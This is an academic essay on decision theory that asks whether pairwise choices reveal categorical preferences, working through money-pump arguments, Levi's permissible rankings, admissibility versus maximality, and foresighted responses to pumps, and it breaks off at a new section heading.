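# Do pairwise choices reveal categorical preferences once exploitation is ruled out?

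## What is a money pump, and what is a categorical preference?

A person prefers one option to another if they take it to be better. Their preferences are cyclic if they prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Many philosophers and economists regard cyclic preferences as irrational, and the best-known argument for that view is the money pump, a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leaves a person with what they had at the start minus some money.

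### Mr. S. and the department head

The earliest example is in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A cynical department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000.

Mr. S. compares the jobs two at a time. He prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship because the extra prestige outweighs $500 of salary, and he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship for the same reason. But the full professorship pays $1,000 less than the assistant professorship, which he considers enough to outweigh the difference in rank, so he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. These preferences form a cycle, even though he has a sensible reason for each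 one.

The department head hears about this and offers Mr. S., who currently has the assistant professorship, the associate post for a small payment, since the difference "must be worth something to you." Mr. S. pays him $25. The department head then offers the full professorship, and Mr. S. pays another $25. Finally, the department head points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too for another payment.

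The story stops there, after Mr. S. has paid $50. If the third favour also costs $25, he ends up back in his original job, $75 poorer, and the department head can start again. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which the victim starts with the full professorship and pays $20 each time, losing $60 per round. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

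The 1955 authors may not have meant their argument to depend on the loss of money. Their stated objection to Mr. S. is that a rational choice selects an option to which he prefers no other, and his cyclic preferences leave him no such option because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. The story of the bribes follows as an illustration, and Gustafsson doubts that they intended it to show a person paying for what he could have kept for free. Later writers made the loss central, and most people now have that version of the argument in mind.

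### The vocabulary of preference

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference. Someone weakly prefers x to y if they consider x at least as good as y. They strictly prefer x to y if they weakly prefer x to y but do not weakly prefer y to x. Most people, for example, would strictly prefer a job that pays $5,500 to the same job at $5,000. Someone is indifferent between x and y if they weakly prefer each to the other, as a passenger might be between two window seats. "Prefers" without a qualifier means "strictly prefers".

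Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person weakly prefers at least one to the other. Someone choosing among investment portfolios may well meet this condition. It looks more demanding when the options differ in kind, and Davidson and colleagues wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They answered that their axiom applies only within a given set of alternatives, so anyone who finds two things impossible to compare can leave one out of the set. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking any rule of rationality.

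A gap of this sort is different from indifference. Gustafsson's example is a person who cannot compare having an apple with having an orange. If the person were indifferent, a small bruise on the apple would be enough to make them prefer the orange. A person with a gap may still be unable to compare the bruised apple with the orange. Gustafsson calls a version of an option a souring if it is worse in one respect and otherwise the same, and a sweetening if it is better in one respect and otherwise the same.

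Transitivity requires that someone who weakly prefers x to y, and y to z, also weakly prefers x to z. A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, should like tea at least as much as water. Acyclicity is weaker and forbids only loops of strict preference. Suppose there is a long row of cups of coffee, each with a few more grains of sugar than the last. A drinker who is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the last violates transitivity but not acyclicity, because these preferences contain no loop of strict preference.

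Gustafsson uses the same drink to construct a true cycle. Suppose you cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but you can taste the difference between one and three. You prefer less sugar when you cannot taste the difference, and the sweeter drink when you can. Then you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

The money-pump argument concerns someone whose preferences stay the same from the first trade to the last. If Mr. S. had changed his mind and liked the full professorship less on Tuesday than on Monday, Davidson and colleagues would treat the Monday job and the Tuesday job as two different alternatives, and his preferences would no longer form a cycle.

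### The argument in steps

The standard argument against cyclic preferences runs as follows.

1. A person prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. At the moment they have z.
2. Someone who prefers one option to another would still prefer it after paying some small fee for it.
3. Someone who prefers one of two options would choose it from the pair.
4. So the person pays to swap z for y, pays again to swap y for x, and pays a third time to swap x for z.
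5. They now have z minus three fees, which by their own lights is worse than the z they could have kept for free.
6. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
7. If a set of preferences forces a person into irrational conduct in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.
8. Therefore cyclic preferences are irrational.

Without the assumption about fees, a person could keep their cyclic preferences and avoid exploitation by never paying for anything. Gustafsson accepts the assumption because anyone who prefers x to y must prefer it by some margin, and a fee can be small enough to be less than that margin. The fees also add up over the series. According to Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, for the pump to work, a person who starts with z and pays a fee of ε at each trade must prefer y − ε to z, x − 2ε to y − ε, and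 z − 3ε to x − 2ε.

Mr. S. could easily meet this condition. If we subtract the bribes from his first year's pay, he moves from an assistant professorship at $6,000 to an associate professorship at $5,475, then to a full professorship at $4,950, and finally back to an assistant professorship at $5,925. Each rise in rank costs him $525 instead of $500, and the last move gains him $975 instead of $1,000, differences that a man with his tastes would probably not notice.

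The rarity of corrupt department heads doesn't affect the argument either, because the assumption in step 7 covers every possible situation. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends this assumption on the ground that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether a person is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. A more common objection is that Mr. S. could see the trap and avoid it. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, reports that critics have suggested both that he might "get the drift" partway through and stop trading, and that he might resolve beforehand to avoid the trades that would ruin him.

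The third step, from preferring something to trading for it, usually goes unstated. In the 1955 story, the department head observes that Mr. S. prefers one job to another and at once names a price, which Mr. S. pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does state the assumption that anyone who finds X at least as desirable as Y should be happy to give up Y for X. How obvious this seems depends on what "prefers" means.

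### Preference as choice and preference as judgement

Economists have often defined preference by choice. In revealed preference theory, to say that someone prefers x to y is to describe what they choose, or would choose, when they must take one or the other. Step 3 is then true by definition. Completeness also follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a person who faces two options must end up with one of them.

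Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another, and they use that judgement to explain choice. Hausman (2023) defends a view of this kind in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. He takes a preference to be a person's overall comparison of two options, and he calls revealed preference theory untenable. Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma have argued against him, so the matter is still in dispute, at least over what economists should mean by "preference". If Hausman is right about preference, step 3 is a claim about how judgement leads to action, and it could be false.

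Davidson and colleagues had already noticed a difficulty with equating preferences and single choices. Mr. S. makes his three choices at different times, so each could reflect a momentary ranking of the jobs that is consistent but gives way to another before the next choice. An observer who equates preferences with particular choices could therefore never establish how anyone ranks more than two things, or show that Mr. S.'s preferences form a cycle. Davidson and colleagues proposed to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with choices as evidence for it. Because this evidence can mislead, they would withdraw the verdict that Mr. S.'s preferences were irrational if it turned out that he had changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after his first two choices.

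### Categorical preference

Choices can mislead when a person changes their mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that they can also mislead when a person has to choose before making up their mind.

Suppose a second candidate, Ms. T., gets the same three offers. She can rank the jobs by title, which puts the full professorship first, the associate professorship second and the assistant professorship last. She can also rank them by salary, which gives the opposite order. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and she has thought hard about which should guide her without ruling out either. Rankings that a person has not ruled out in this way are permissible rankings. Two of Ms. T.'s permissible rankings conflict, and she has not resolved the conflict.

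Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defines a person as categorically weakly preferring x to y if every permissible ranking puts x at least as high as y. The preference is strict if the converse does not also hold. Ms. T. has no categorical preference between any two of the three jobs, because her rankings disagree about every pair. If the department head cut the salary of the full professorship to $4,900, though, Ms. T. would categorically prefer the original offer, which has the same title and higher pay.

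Ms. T. is not indifferent between the jobs either. If she found them equally good, an extra $25 on the associate professor's salary would make her prefer that job to the assistant professorship. It does not, because the associate post still has the better title and the lower pay.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, describes a conflict with the same structure between two people, Tony and George, who must settle on a joint policy for the Iraq War. Tony ranks leaving at once first, a phased withdrawal second, and staying the course third. George ranks them in the reverse order. Levi argues that if they are to deliberate together without begging the question, they should keep both points of view open, and that they may have to adopt a policy before they agree on who is right.

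Ms. T. also has a deadline. Suppose the only jobs left are the associate and the assistant professorship, so she must take one of them, and she takes the associate professorship. If preference is defined as choice from a pair, she has revealed a preference for it. But she has no categorical preference for it in Levi's sense, because she has not given up the ranking by salary, which puts it below the assistant professorship.

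She might choose exactly as Mr. S. does, taking the full professorship over the associate, the associate over the assistant, and the assistant over the full. In each case, the job she chooses is better than the one she rejects on one of her two rankings. But her strict categorical preferences cannot form a cycle, because every permissible ranking is transitive and a cycle would require at least one ranking to put an option above itself. An observer who saw only the three choices could not tell whether the chooser had cyclic preferences, like Mr. S., or no categorical preference among the jobs.

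The first question these cases raise is whether a refusal to trade under threat of a money pump shows that a preference is missing. Suppose the department head describes all three trades before any money changes hands, and Mr. S. then declines to pay for the associate professorship. He may still think it a better job than the assistant professorship and refuse only because of the trades that would follow. But if people always chose what they preferred, his refusal would prove that he does not prefer it, and his preferences would not form a cycle.

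Suppose Ms. T. has the assistant professorship and accepts a single offer to exchange it for the associate one, with no further offers and no way for anyone to exploit her. If we conclude that she categorically prefers her new job, we are inferring a preference from a choice. This reverses step 3 of the money-pump argument, which goes from preference to choice, so it needs its own defence.

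## How can someone choose one option over another without categorically preferring it?

According to Levi, a choice needs less support than a categorical preference. Ms. T. may take the associate professorship if at least one of her permissible rankings puts it first among the jobs still open. She categorically prefers it to the assistant professorship only if none of her permissible rankings puts the assistant professorship higher.

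### Permissible rankings and admissible options

In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi traces permissible rankings to what he calls value commitments, which include moral principles, professional obligations, economic interests, political loyalties and aesthetic values. A value commitment limits how a person may rank their options, but it rarely leaves only one permissible ranking. Suppose Jones has borrowed money from Smith and can repay her in cash, by cheque, or not at all. If he accepts an obligation to repay his debts, he must rank both forms of payment above not paying. The obligation has no bearing on how cash and cheque compare, and Levi stresses that it does not make them equal. So Jones categorically prefers either form of payment to not paying, but this commitment gives him no categorical preference between cash and cheque.

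Besides being complete and transitive, each permissible ranking must meet the conditions John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set for ranking lotteries. Numbers can then represent the ranking, and both their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. For example, if three options have the values 2, 1 and 0, the middle option ranks equally with an even chance of the other two.

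Let S be the set of available options and V the set of permissible rankings. An option x is admissible in S if *some* ranking in V puts x at least as high as every option in S. Categorical preference requires agreement among *all* the rankings in V.

When S contains only x and y, x is admissible unless every permissible ranking puts y strictly above x. So if someone chooses only admissible options and takes x from the pair, we can conclude that at least one of their permissible rankings does not put y strictly above x. We cannot conclude anything about their other rankings.

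In one unusual case, a person can even choose one option while strictly categorically preferring the other. Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), compares two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The single-toss bet has the higher expected value unless the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails, in which case the bets are equally good. If all biases are permissible, a person strictly categorically prefers the single-toss bet. But the ten-toss bet still counts as admissible because it ties at the two extremes. Bradley repairs the definition of admissibility by excluding any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as the ten-toss bet. Choosing x over y then does show that the person doesn't strictly categorically prefer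 y.

If several options are admissible, a person may use a secondary criterion to pick one. Levi's usual example is security, by which he means choosing the admissible option whose lowest expected value is highest. He does not require anyone to use this criterion, and he denies that an option chosen this way is better than the others. In his view, a secondary criterion reflects a subordinate part of the person's goals, which guides the choice only when the permissible rankings do not settle it.

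When outcomes are uncertain, a person may be undecided about their probabilities, their value, or both. Levi pairs every permissible probability with every permissible valuation, and each pair yields a ranking by expected utility. This rule can remove a categorical preference. Suppose one box contains an apple if a coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails, and a second box contains the reverse. Someone who thinks heads is likely and prefers apples will choose the first box, as will someone who thinks tails is likely and prefers oranges. But under Levi's rule, a person who is undecided between these two outlooks must also consider the pair in which heads is likely and oranges are better, which favours the second box. They therefore have no categorical preference for the first box, even though both original outlooks favour it.

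Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish raised a difficulty of this kind in 1989, and Levi calls it serious. Levi replies that a person's probabilities should depend on their evidence and not on their values, so someone who is undecided about both their probabilities and their values should take all four combinations seriously. If he is right, agreement among the outlooks a person began with is not enough for a categorical preference.

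### Two gambles and a safe option

Levi's own example involves uncertainty only about probabilities. Exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, is true. Gamble G1 pays $55 if H1 is true and loses $45 if H2 is true. Gamble G2 pays $55 if H2 is true and loses $45 if H1 is true. The safe option R pays nothing in either case. Levi assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the person, and that every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible for H1.

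If p is the probability of H1, the expected value of G1 is 100p − 45 dollars and that of G2 is 55 − 100p dollars. R is therefore at least as good as G1 if p is 0.45 or less, and at least as good as G2 if p is 0.55 or more. In a choice between R and only one of the gambles, both options are admissible. With all three options available, R is no longer admissible, because at least one gamble has a positive expected value whatever p is. Both gambles have an expected value of $5 at p = 0.5, and one of them has a higher expected value at any other p.

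Levi contrasts two people who might take R when the only alternative is G1. One is a strict Bayesian, who is committed to a single probability for H1 but may not know exactly what it is. To choose R, this person must treat p as 0.45 or less. G2 is then worth at least $10, so they should choose G2 if all three options become available. They should also act on the same probability in every other choice. The other person, whom Levi calls a quasi-Bayesian, has considered the matter and regards many probabilities as permissible. Taking R does not commit this person to a low value of p, and they may act on a different permissible probability in the next choice.

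The quasi-Bayesian might have picked R over G1 for its security, since R's lowest expected value is $0 and G1's is −$45. By the same criterion they would take R over G2. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that a person should always maximise the lowest expected value, without first asking which options are admissible. A follower of their theory would also take R from both pairs, but would be acting on a settled ranking of R above both gambles. An observer who saw only these two choices could not tell this person from a follower of Levi who used security as a secondary criterion. Their choices would differ if all three options were available, because Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommend R and Levi forbids it.

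Walley, a statistician who also represents beliefs by sets of probabilities, worried about these choices of R. If the person faces both pairs and takes R each time, they gain nothing. Taking G1 and then G2 would have won them $55 on one gamble and lost them $45 on the other, for a certain gain of $10. Levi replies that a person who expects both choices should consider them together and accept both gambles. If they don't expect a second choice, he sees nothing wrong with taking R in the first, and if they are unsure, they can include that uncertainty in their calculations.

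### Property gamma and the dispute over maximality

These choices violate property gamma, the well-known condition that an option admissible in each of several sets is also admissible when those sets are combined. R is admissible in {G1, R} and in {G2, R}, but not in {G1, G2, R}.

Bradley, who calls gamma union consistency, motivates it with a restaurant menu. If you would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, you should choose steak when all three are available. He counts the violation of gamma against Levi's theory. But the menu example is persuasive largely because we assume that the diner thinks steak is the best of the three. R, by contrast, is best against G1 only if H1 is fairly unlikely, and best against G2 only if H2 is fairly unlikely. No single probability makes R best against both, so the two reasons for choosing it cannot be combined. Levi therefore treats the violation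 as a sign that the options are not comparable, not that the chooser is irrational.

Using security as a secondary criterion also violates property alpha, which requires an option that is admissible in a large set to remain admissible in any smaller set that contains it. Bradley gives an example with another coin of unknown bias. A person can take £3 for certain or a bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and they take the £3 because it is more secure. Then they are also offered a bet that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. Whatever the coin's bias, one of the two bets now has a higher expected value than £3, so the £3 is no longer admissible. The £10 bet is the more secure of the two, so the person switches to it. Adding an option they do not choose has changed their choice between the other two. Levi accepts results like this because he does not regard the choices as expressing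 an overall ranking.

The main alternative to Levi's rule is maximality, which permits any option unless some other available option is better on every permissible ranking. Amartya Sen and Walley both defend it. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. If the ranking is incomplete, there may be a maximal option but no optimal one. R is maximal in Levi's example because neither gamble has a positive expected value at every probability. Maximality also satisfies gamma.

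Levi objects that maximality does not distinguish between decisions that differ in an important way. He changes the gambles so that each either wins $45 or loses $55. G1 is then better than R only if p is above 0.55, and G2 is better than R only if p is below 0.45. Between those values R is the best of the three, so it is admissible even when both gambles are available.

| | Win $55 or lose $45 | Win $45 or lose $55 |
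|---|---|---|
| Admissible in a choice between R and one gamble | Both options | Both options |
| Admissible among all three | G1 and G2 | G1, G2 and R |
| Maximal among all three | G1, G2 and R | G1, G2 and R |
| Categorical preferences among the three | None | None |

The person's categorical preferences are the same in both versions, since some probability favours each option over each of the others. The maximal options are the same too. But R is never the best choice with the better gambles, and sometimes is with the worse ones. A list of categorical preferences omits this difference, so Levi concludes that such a list is not enough to guide choice. He compares choosing R in the first version to accepting a proposition already ruled out as impossible.

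Walley points out that the two rules agree if the person can also choose at random. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the better gambles has an expected value of $5 whichever hypothesis is true, so this mixed option is always better than R, and R is not maximal. With the worse gambles, the coin toss has an expected value of −$5, and R remains maximal. Levi answers that people usually cannot choose every mixture of their options. If they always could, he adds, nobody would face a choice between exactly two options, and revealed preference theory would lose its basis.

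The same difference arises in Ms. T.'s choice among all three jobs. The associate professorship ranks second by both title and salary, so neither ranking alone makes it admissible. But Levi argues that if two evaluations are permissible, their weighted averages are too, since an average preserves every comparison on which the two agree. Suppose the best job on each ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0, and she values every dollar equally. The associate professorship scores 0.5 for salary. If it scores 0.7 for title, equal weights give it 0.6 and the other two jobs 0.5 each, so it becomes admissible. If it scores only 0.3 for title, no weighting puts it first. Levi calls such an option second worst, because it is closer to the worst option than to the best. The associate professorship is maximal with either title score.

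Bradley prefers maximality despite admitting that it permits too much. He points out that adding a trivial consolation prize to the bet on ten heads in a row makes it maximal again, although it is still a poor alternative to betting on a single toss. He therefore regards maximality as a minimum condition for rational choice. Levi's rule is stricter and fits better with the idea that a choice should be best on some view the person takes seriously. But with only two options, x and y, the two rules permit the same choices, because x is both admissible and maximal if some ranking does not put y above it. On either rule, a person may choose x from a pair without categorically preferring it.

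### A cycle of choices without a cycle of preferences

A secondary criterion can even lead someone with transitive rankings to choose in a cycle. The following example is mine, not Levi's. A tenant comparing three flats, x, y and z, has three permissible rankings, one by quiet, one by rent and one by light. Higher numbers are better.

| Ranking | Flat x | Flat y | Flat z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 | 1 | 0 |
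| Rent | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The tenant has not decided which ranking matters most. When she chooses between two flats, she takes the one that places higher on most of the rankings. She chooses x over y because it is quieter and has better light, y over z because it is quieter and cheaper, and z over x because it is cheaper and has better light. Her choices form a cycle, but she has no categorical preference between any two flats, because the flat she rejects always places higher on one ranking.

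Now suppose she has flat z and must pay a fee for each swap, and each fee lowers the value of the flat she gets by 0.1 on every ranking. The fee is too small to change any majority, so she swaps z for y, y for x and x for z. After three fees she is back in z, and its values have fallen from 0, 1 and 2 to −0.3, 0.7 and 1.7. Since z without the fees is above z with them on every ranking, she categorically prefers what she had at the start to what she has now, just as she categorically prefers x to x minus a fee.

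The cycle persists even if every weighted average of the three rankings is also permissible. In that case, x does better than y whenever rent has less than a third of the total weight, which is true of five-ninths of the possible weightings if we treat them all evenly. The same fraction holds for y over z and for z over x, so a majority of the permissible rankings still favours each swap.

Levi applied this idea to the money pump in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002). According to Rabinowicz, Levi pointed out that when several aspects of comparison are in unresolved conflict, a cycle in a person's pairwise choices does not imply a cycle in their categorical preferences, because those preferences leave the options incomparable. Levi separately argues that a person who falls for the pump never chooses an option dominated by another available at the time. Whether people choose as Levi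 describes is partly an experimental question, and Angner (2002), in *Levi's account of preference reversals*, argues that the available evidence appears to count against Levi's specific account of experimental subjects.

### Could categorical preferences themselves form a cycle?

The tenant's example shows that cyclic choices are compatible with acyclic categorical preferences, but not that categorical preferences are always acyclic. They are always acyclic in Levi's theory, though only because he requires each permissible ranking to be transitive.

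Someone could reject that requirement. Suppose Mr. S. insists that he has weighed title against salary for each pair of jobs, that each of his three preferences is his final judgement about that pair, and that he has no unresolved conflict. No set of transitive rankings could produce all three judgements as categorical preferences. Levi could suggest that Mr. S. is as undecided as Ms. T., but the choices alone would not prove it. If Mr. S. is right about himself, Levi's theory does not describe him, and we would need some other argument to show that he is irrational. Rabinowicz believes that he and Levi largely agree that transitivity has a strong claim to be a canon of rationality, but he does not think a money pump can establish that it is one.

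Rabinowicz discusses an example by G. F. Schumm that gives a reason to question the assumption. Three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, x, y and z, each contain one red, one blue and one green ball, in shades that differ from box to box. A buyer prefers some shades to others but cannot distinguish very similar ones.

The table of flats also describes Schumm's boxes if we replace quiet, rent and light with the attractiveness of the red, blue and green balls. Suppose the buyer can see a difference of two points but not of one. The only visible difference between x and y is that y has the better blue ball, so the buyer prefers y. Likewise, the buyer prefers z to y because the only visible difference is z's better green ball, and x to z because the only visible difference is x's better red ball. These preferences form a cycle in the opposite direction to the tenant's.

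Unlike the tenant, who always had a reason to choose the other option, the buyer never has one. In each comparison, the preferred box looks better in one colour and the other two colours are tied. If we applied Levi's definition of categorical preference to the three colours, the buyer would strictly categorically prefer y to x, z to y, and x to z, so the definition alone does not prevent a cycle. Levi can exclude this cycle only by denying that the comparisons by colour are permissible rankings, on the grounds that their ties are not transitive. The red balls in x and y look the same, as do those in y and z, but the one in x looks better than the one in z.

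A defender of Levi might say that the buyer has not used all the evidence. Since the buyer can tell the red balls in x and z apart but cannot tell either from the one in y, the buyer could infer that y's shade lies in between, and rank the shades accordingly. Each colour would then give a transitive ranking, the rankings would conflict, and the buyer would have no categorical preference among the boxes. This reply works if the buyer cares about the shades themselves, but it is less convincing if the buyer cares only about how the balls look. Rabinowicz adds that ties of this kind can also arise when someone notices a difference but thinks it too small to matter, and more evidence about the shades would not change their mind. Levi's claim therefore holds for cycles that come from conflict between transitive rankings, but Schumm's cycle has a different source.

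### Incomplete preferences or indeterminate ones?

Having several permissible rankings can be interpreted in more than one way. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. It seems reasonable for this person not to judge the law career at least as preferred as the clarinet career, or the reverse. On one interpretation, their preferences are incomplete, so they do not weakly prefer either career to the other. On another, their preferences are complete but indeterminate, so they weakly prefer at least one career to the other, but it is indeterminate which. Similarly, some people hold that a man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, although nothing settles which.

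A set of permissible rankings could represent either incomplete or indeterminate preferences. If the person's preferences are incomplete, she might act on any of the rankings, but she has no preference where they disagree. If her preferences are indeterminate, each ranking is one way of making them precise. Every ranking is complete, so "she weakly prefers law to the clarinet or the clarinet to law" is true on all of them, even if neither half is true on every one. Levi's categorical preferences would then be the preferences she determinately has.

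Gustafsson argues that the difference is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity. He thinks the argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate. A pump that Rabinowicz describes shows why completeness matters. Suppose a person is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but strictly prefers x to z. They start with x. An exploiter gives them $1 to swap x for y and $1 to swap y for z, then charges them $5 to swap z for x. They end up with x again and have lost $3.

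The exploiter recovers the money only because the person strictly prefers x to z. Someone whose preferences violate transitivity might find z at least as good as y, and y at least as good as x, but not find z at least as good as x. If their preferences must be complete, they therefore strictly prefer x to z, and the exploiter can charge them for the last swap. But without that requirement, they might be unable to compare x with z, and then no preference would lead them to pay the $5.

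Levi's own view is closer to incompleteness, although he often uses the word "indeterminate". He denies that a permissible probability or ranking is true or false, using an argument he credits to the statistician L. J. Savage. If someone regards 0.2 and 0.8 as permissible probabilities of rain and thinks each has an even chance of being correct, they ought to give rain a probability of 0.5. They would then have a single definite probability and no longer be undecided. Levi concludes that being undecided between probabilities is different from being uncertain which of them is correct, and he extends this conclusion to value judgements.

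He does accept that there are facts about which attitudes a person holds. If Ms. T. has suspended judgement between title and salary, it is a fact about her that she has not ranked the associate professorship above, below or level with the assistant one. On this account it is false, not merely indeterminate, that she weakly prefers one of them, so her categorical preferences have a gap there. But calling her preferences incomplete does not fully describe her state of mind either. As the two versions of Levi's gambles showed, two people can have the same gaps in their categorical preferences and still differ in which options are admissible for them.

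The tenant's choices do not reveal cyclic preferences on either interpretation. If her preferences are incomplete, she has no preference among the three flats. If they are indeterminate, every way of making them precise is transitive. When she takes x instead of y, she does not act against any preference if her preferences are incomplete, but if they are indeterminate, it may be neither true nor false that she has taken the flat she likes less.

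## What does refusing a trade show when a money pump threatens?

The department head makes money from Mr. S. only while Mr. S. keeps accepting his offers. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that someone in this position can see where the offers are leading, turn one down and stop the pump. He wrote that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders."

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz explains why a defender of the money-pump argument cannot answer by supposing that Mr. S. is unaware of the plan. Even a perfectly rational person can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. Mr. S.'s loss counts against his preferences only if he knows as much as the department head, including every offer still to come. So we have to ask what a person with cyclic preferences would do if they knew the whole plan, and what an observer could learn from watching them.

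### Three trades, known in advance

Mr. S. starts with an assistant professorship (x). He prefers an associate professorship (y) to x, a full professorship (z) to y, and x to z. The department head tells him that he will offer y for x, then z for y, then x for z, each for a fee of ε, and will stop as soon as Mr. S. refuses. The fees are too small to reverse any of the three preferences.

Mr. S. can decide what to do by backward induction, working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present one. If he reached the third offer, he would have z minus two fees and could swap it for x minus three fees. He prefers x to z, so he would accept. At the second offer, he therefore knows that taking z would eventually leave him with x minus three fees. He would rather keep y minus one fee, so he refuses. At the first offer, he knows he can keep y if he takes it. He prefers y minus one fee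 to x, so he accepts.

| Offer | What he has if he refuses | What he seems to get if he accepts | What he ends up with if he accepts | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y for x | x | y − ε | y − ε | Accept |
| z for y | y − ε | z − 2ε | x − 3ε | Refuse |
| x for z | z − 2ε | x − 3ε | x − 3ε | Would accept |

If each fee is $25, Mr. S. becomes an associate professor with $5,475 for the first year and makes no further trades. At the second offer, he is in effect choosing between this job and an assistant professorship at $5,925. He refuses because the higher rank costs him only $450, and he was already willing to give up $500 for it.

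Mr. S. accepts y in place of x and then refuses to give up y for z, even though he prefers z to y. He refuses because he prefers y minus one fee to x minus three fees, which tells us nothing about how he compares y with z. An observer would naturally conclude that he prefers y to both of the other jobs, but would be right only about x. A colleague who ranked y, the associate professorship, first would make the same two choices. Since the third offer never comes, the observer never sees Mr. S. choose x over z.

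His refusal depends on his preference for x over z. If he preferred z to x, he could safely accept the second offer, because he would then turn down the third and keep z.

Schick's reply suggests that Mr. S. might refuse the first offer, and Rabinowicz describes a case in which he would. Suppose Mr. S. preferred x minus three fees to y minus one fee, but still preferred x to x minus three fees. He would then expect to accept the second and third offers if he accepted the first. His first choice would therefore be between x and x minus three fees, so he would refuse to trade. He would refuse even though he prefers y minus one fee to x, and an observer might wrongly conclude that he doesn't prefer y to x. His refusal shows only that he would rather keep his job for free than pay three fees for it.

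Rabinowicz proves that a person who uses backward induction is safe from any pump of this kind, no matter how many options or rounds it has. If they accept the first trade, they have correctly predicted what they will end up with, and they prefer it to what they had. They also stop before completing a round. Otherwise they would end up with something they had held earlier, having paid more fees, and it would have been better to stop the first time they had it.

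For this defence to work, Mr. S. must know which offers are coming and predict his own choices. Gustafsson describes a person who considers all the possible outcomes, picks an acceptable one and sets out towards it without asking whether they will later change course. If Mr. S. did this, he might aim for the full professorship and accept the first two offers. When the third came, he would prefer the assistant professorship and pay for that too. Some philosophers think a rational person would stick to the plan, but Rabinowicz reports Levi's view that, at the start, Mr. S. can only predict his later choices, not control them.

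### When the offers keep coming

Dougherty observes in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that Schick's reply works only if a person who refuses an offer can keep what they have. Rabinowicz removed this protection in 2000 by making the department head persistent. There are still exactly three offers, but if Mr. S. refuses one, the department head repeats it at the next stage.

Mr. S.'s final holding now depends only on how many times he trades. With no trades he has x, with one y minus one fee, with two z minus two fees, and with three x minus three fees. We can again start from the last stage, where Mr. S. will accept whatever the department head offers, because he always prefers it to what he has and no further offers will follow.

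At the second stage, he therefore knows that he will make one more trade later, whatever he does now. If he has already traded once, he will end up with three trades if he accepts and two if he refuses. He prefers x minus three fees to z minus two fees, so he accepts. If he has not traded yet, he will end up with two trades if he accepts and one if he refuses. He prefers z minus two fees to y minus one fee, so he also accepts.

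At the first stage, he knows that two more trades will follow whatever he does. Accepting leads to x minus three fees and refusing leads to z minus two fees, so he accepts. He ends up as an assistant professor with $5,925 instead of $6,000, even though he foresaw every step.

The result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds. Suppose Mr. S. knows at some stage that he will accept every later offer. If he also accepts the current one, he will end up one step further along the cycle than if he refuses. He prefers each item in the cycle to the one before it, so he accepts. Since he accepts at the last stage, he also accepts at the one before it, and so on back to the first.

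Mr. S.'s acceptances are no easier to interpret than his refusal was. He prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one, but that is not why he first swaps x for y, because he knows he will not keep the associate job. At all three stages, he is choosing between x minus three fees and z minus two fees. Each acceptance directly expresses the same preference, though an observer could take the three as evidence of three different ones.

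Someone may even accept an option they consider worse than what they have. Suppose another assistant professor ranks the full professorship first, the assistant professorship second and the associate professorship last. In the original series, where the offers stop at the first refusal, he must pass through the associate professorship to reach the full one. So he swaps x for y, even though he prefers x, then swaps y for z and stops.

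The full series of acceptances is better evidence than any single one. A person with foresight and a fixed, complete and transitive ranking of the outcomes would never accept all three persistent offers, because they could refuse them all and keep x, which is better than x minus three fees. If a person accepts all three knowing the whole plan, their choices across the stages do not follow any such ranking.

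But we still cannot conclude that their categorical preferences form a cycle. The tenant from earlier chooses whichever of two flats does better on most of her three rankings. If a letting agent made her persistent offers, she would compare two final outcomes at each stage and choose the one that does better on most of her rankings, and she would accept every offer for the same reason that Mr. S. does. Rabinowicz defines preference by what a person would consider worthy of choice if they had to choose between just two options. On that definition the tenant has cyclic preferences, but she still has no categorical preference among the flats.

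### Does backward induction assume too much?

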